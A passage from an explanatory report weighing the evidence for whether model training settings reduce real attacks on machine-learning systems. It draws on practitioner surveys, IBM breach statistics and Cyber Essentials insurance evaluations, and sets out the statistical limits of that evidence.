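A training setting could have mattered in at most five of the 24 cases (21%), or 14 (58%) if all nine vague cases were also attacks on models. The details of the five suggest a lower figure. Two were image-recognition errors in autonomous vehicles, which the practitioners doubted anyone had caused on purpose. In another, job applicants had adjusted their applications to suit a hiring system. In one of the poisoning cases, workers who felt threatened by automation stalled or sabotaged the labelling of training data. Resistant settings might have reduced the effect of the bad labels, but checking the labels would have been a more obvious remedy.

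Grosse and colleagues recruited partly from online communities for machine-learning practitioners, including one for a toolbox of adversarial attacks and defences. Their sample may therefore include a larger share of people who look for such attacks than the industry as a whole. On the other hand, people can miss a successful adversarial example because it looks just like an ordinary mistake. *Towards more Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security* surveyed 271 practitioners about how they use AI and found that the conditions for all six attacks it studied occur in practice, so a low number of reported attacks doesn't mean there are few opportunities for them.

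More recent figures come from IBM (2026), which sponsors an annual study of data breaches by the Ponemon Institute, a research firm. The 2026 edition covers 602 organisations that suffered a breach between March 2025 and February 2026. More than 20% reported a breach that targeted an AI model or application, up from 13% in the previous edition (IBM, 2025). These are shares of organisations that had already suffered a breach, so they don't measure the risk to an average company.

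The most common causes were compromised plug-ins, applications or programming interfaces (27%) and cloud misconfigurations (another 27%), both of which lie outside the models themselves. Cloud misconfigurations are errors in IT settings, such as leaving a storage folder open to the internet, and changing a training setting such as weight decay would not fix them. If the two groups don't overlap, other causes account for the remaining 46%, and some of those may also be unrelated to training.

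IBM's study also found that 92% of organisations with an AI-related incident had inadequate access controls (limits on who can use a system), according to Joos (2026) in *IBM finds 92% of companies hit by AI security breaches lacked basic*. Better access controls are very likely a good idea, but the figure doesn't prove that they prevent breaches, because the study has no comparison group of companies without breaches. If 92% of all companies had inadequate controls, the breached ones would be no different from the rest. IBM also sells security products, so it has a commercial interest in the finding.

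Better incident records would help answer this question. *Practice-Informed, Practice-Ready* (2024) proposes a common set of categories for AI security incidents. To show whether training settings matter, each record would also have to include the model's training configuration and the result of replaying the attack on a model trained with different settings.

### Evidence from ordinary IT

People in ordinary IT security have debated the same question with more data. Cyber Essentials, a British government scheme launched in 2014, certifies that an organisation has five basic controls: firewalls, securely configured devices, limits on user accounts, protection against malicious software, and prompt security updates. For the basic certificate, an assessor checks the organisation's answers to a questionnaire. A higher level adds independent testing.

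Pye Tait Consulting's *Cyber Essentials Scheme Impact Evaluation* (2024), written for the government, cites a 2015 study in which the scheme's controls dealt with 99% of the vulnerabilities that attackers could reach from the internet. That is a technical result, much like robust accuracy. The outcome evidence comes from insurance. In 2022, certified organisations made 80% fewer claims than organisations with the same policy but no certificate. In a speech for the scheme's tenth anniversary, *Cyber Essentials 10 years on*, a UK government minister cited a newer figure of 92% as proof that the scheme works.

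Organisations choose whether to get certified, so neither figure comes from an experiment. Certified organisations told Pye Tait Consulting that they would very likely have put the controls in place anyway, and the evaluators suggest that such organisations may already be more inclined towards security. They are also a small minority, as fewer than 1% of eligible organisations held a certificate in early 2024, according to The Record, a cybersecurity news site.

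Selection probably accounts for some of the gap, but it would be surprising if it accounted for all of it. Suppose the certificate does nothing, but careful organisations make one claim per 100 policies a year and careless ones make five. Certified organisations would then make 80% fewer claims only if all of them were careful and all the uncertified ones were careless. More generally, for a single trait such as carelessness to produce an 80% gap alone, careless organisations must claim at least five times as often as careful ones, and must also be at least five times as common among the uncertified as among the certified. For a 92% gap, both ratios would have to be above 12.

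Unless the insurance comparison took company size into account, it may have understated how effective certification is, because larger companies are more likely both to be certified and to notice breaches or attacks. About 31% of large British companies held the certificate in the scheme's 2023 figures, against 0.2% of those with fewer than ten staff. In DSIT's 2026 survey, 69% of large businesses had noticed a breach or attack in the past year, compared with 42% of the smallest.

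Claims are also an imperfect measure of breaches. An organisation may not notice an attack, or may decide that the loss is too small to claim for. Pye Tait Consulting did not try to count attacks, partly because organisations are reluctant to disclose them. The evaluators considered tracking organisations from before certification to at least a year after it, which would have dealt with much of the selection problem. They chose a faster comparison instead, surveying 606 current and former certificate holders and 516 organisations that had never held one.

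Among 315 certificate holders who used the scheme to manage risks from suppliers, only 8% had noticed fewer incidents since they began, 35% had noticed no reduction, and 57% couldn't say. On the day the evaluation came out, the minister nevertheless claimed in a speech that organisations which require the certificate from their suppliers have fewer such incidents. The minister may have drawn on other data, but this survey is weak support for the claim.

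Self-reports of adoption look unreliable here too. In DSIT's 2026 survey, 5% of businesses, or about 71,000, said they held the certificate. The scheme certified 31,294 organisations of every kind in the year to February 2024. Growth since then may explain some of the difference, but some respondents were probably mistaken. Answers to surveys of AI security practices can't be checked this way because there is no register of certificates to compare them with.

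### When precautions seem to cause attacks

Simple comparisons can also make good precautions look useless or even harmful. Gandal, Moore and colleagues point out in *Empirically Evaluating the Effect of Security Precautions on Cyber Incidents* that firms with more precautions often report more attacks, because many firms invest in security only after a break-in.

The same thing may be happening with AI. In Grosse and colleagues' survey, practitioners whose systems had been attacked reported more protective measures, but this correlation doesn't show that the measures attract attackers.

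To get around this problem, Gandal and colleagues used an instrumental variable, which affects attacks only by changing how many precautions a firm takes. They based it on Israeli firms' answers to questions about a cybersecurity directive. If some firms took precautions because of the directive rather than because of a breach, comparing them with other firms can isolate the effect of the precautions. The method fails if the firms that respond to a directive were already at lower or higher risk than the rest.

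Good evidence of this kind is scarce even in ordinary IT. The discussion-paper version of *Empirically Evaluating the Effect of Security Precautions on Cyber Incidents* opens by noting that its authors knew of no econometric evidence that a firm's investment in defences makes an incident less likely. In *Evidence-based cybersecurity policy?*, Woods and Seymour (2023) reviewed studies of which security measures work and found that the two most effective were reducing the number of systems exposed to the internet and installing updates quickly. They add that no authority collects such evidence and ranks measures by it. Both work at Coalition, a cyber insurer, which gives them access to relevant experience but also an interest in the subject.

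### What carries over to training settings

The methods used to study software updates apply to model configuration better than the results do. An update closes a known hole to every attacker and rarely makes the software work less well. A training setting only changes how often an attack succeeds, may help one attacker while hindering another, and often lowers clean accuracy. An 80% fall in claims among organisations that install updates is therefore no reason to expect a similar fall among teams that tune weight decay.

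Outcomes are also much harder to measure for attacks on models than for ordinary breaches, because so few organisations report such attacks. Suppose a precaution halves the number of organisations attacked, and researchers want an 80% chance of detecting that effect. For ordinary breaches, which 43% of British businesses reported in the past year, they need about 70 organisations with the precaution and 70 without. In Grosse and colleagues' survey, 3.6% of practitioners described an attack on machine learning, and at that rate researchers need about 1,270 organisations in each group.

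A service that attackers target every day could get an answer much sooner. The marketplace in the previous section receives 100 altered pictures a day. It could send a random half of its uploads to a model with new settings and the other half to the old model, have staff check a sample of both, and compare how many banned goods got through. This would test the settings against real attackers rather than simulated ones, including attackers who adapt.

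### Is it worth following without proof?

Following the guidance now is reasonable because it can take very little extra effort. For example, choosing a better weight decay for adversarial training takes no extra computation, so a team already planning to train the model has no reason to wait for insurance data before doing so. A manager at a medium-sized transport business made a similar case for Cyber Essentials in an interview for DSIT, comparing the scheme to checking that the door is locked when you leave the house.

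Some of the guidance costs more, and its value depends heavily on how often attacks occur. Suppose a review of the training settings costs £2,000 and makes attacks 10 percentage points less likely to succeed. If a company has a 3.6% chance of facing one attack, the review pays for itself only if a successful attack would cost more than about £556,000. The marketplace receives 36,500 altered pictures a year, so the same review would stop 3,650 more of them, at about 55p each.

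Critics worry that a team that has followed the guidance may believe it is safer than it is and stop looking for problems. Cyber Essentials gives some reason for this concern. Of its users, 82% are confident that the controls protect them against common threats, and 53% seem to have no other outside check on their security, although the scheme isn't designed to stop advanced, targeted attacks. Pye Tait Consulting also mentions possible overconfidence among users.

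Other results from the same evaluation suggest that certification does not make people complacent. Certificate holders rated their concern about a successful attack at 5.8 out of 10, while organisations that had never been certified rated theirs at 3.7. But worried organisations may be more likely to get certified, so the comparison has the same weakness as the insurance figures. It also measures concern rather than whether anyone skipped other precautions.

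Work on training settings could also divert effort from likelier attacks. In DSIT's 2026 survey, 38% of British businesses had experienced phishing, in which attackers trick people with fake messages, and only 47% required a second proof of identity at login, such as a code sent to a phone. Most companies that use AI should strengthen their login checks well before they worry about curvature. The objection has less force for companies that train their own models, because the engineer who sets the weight decay seldom manages logins, so the two jobs compete more for money than for anyone's time.

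The guidance probably creates less false assurance if teams have to report a test result, because someone would then have to explain a weak model's poor result.
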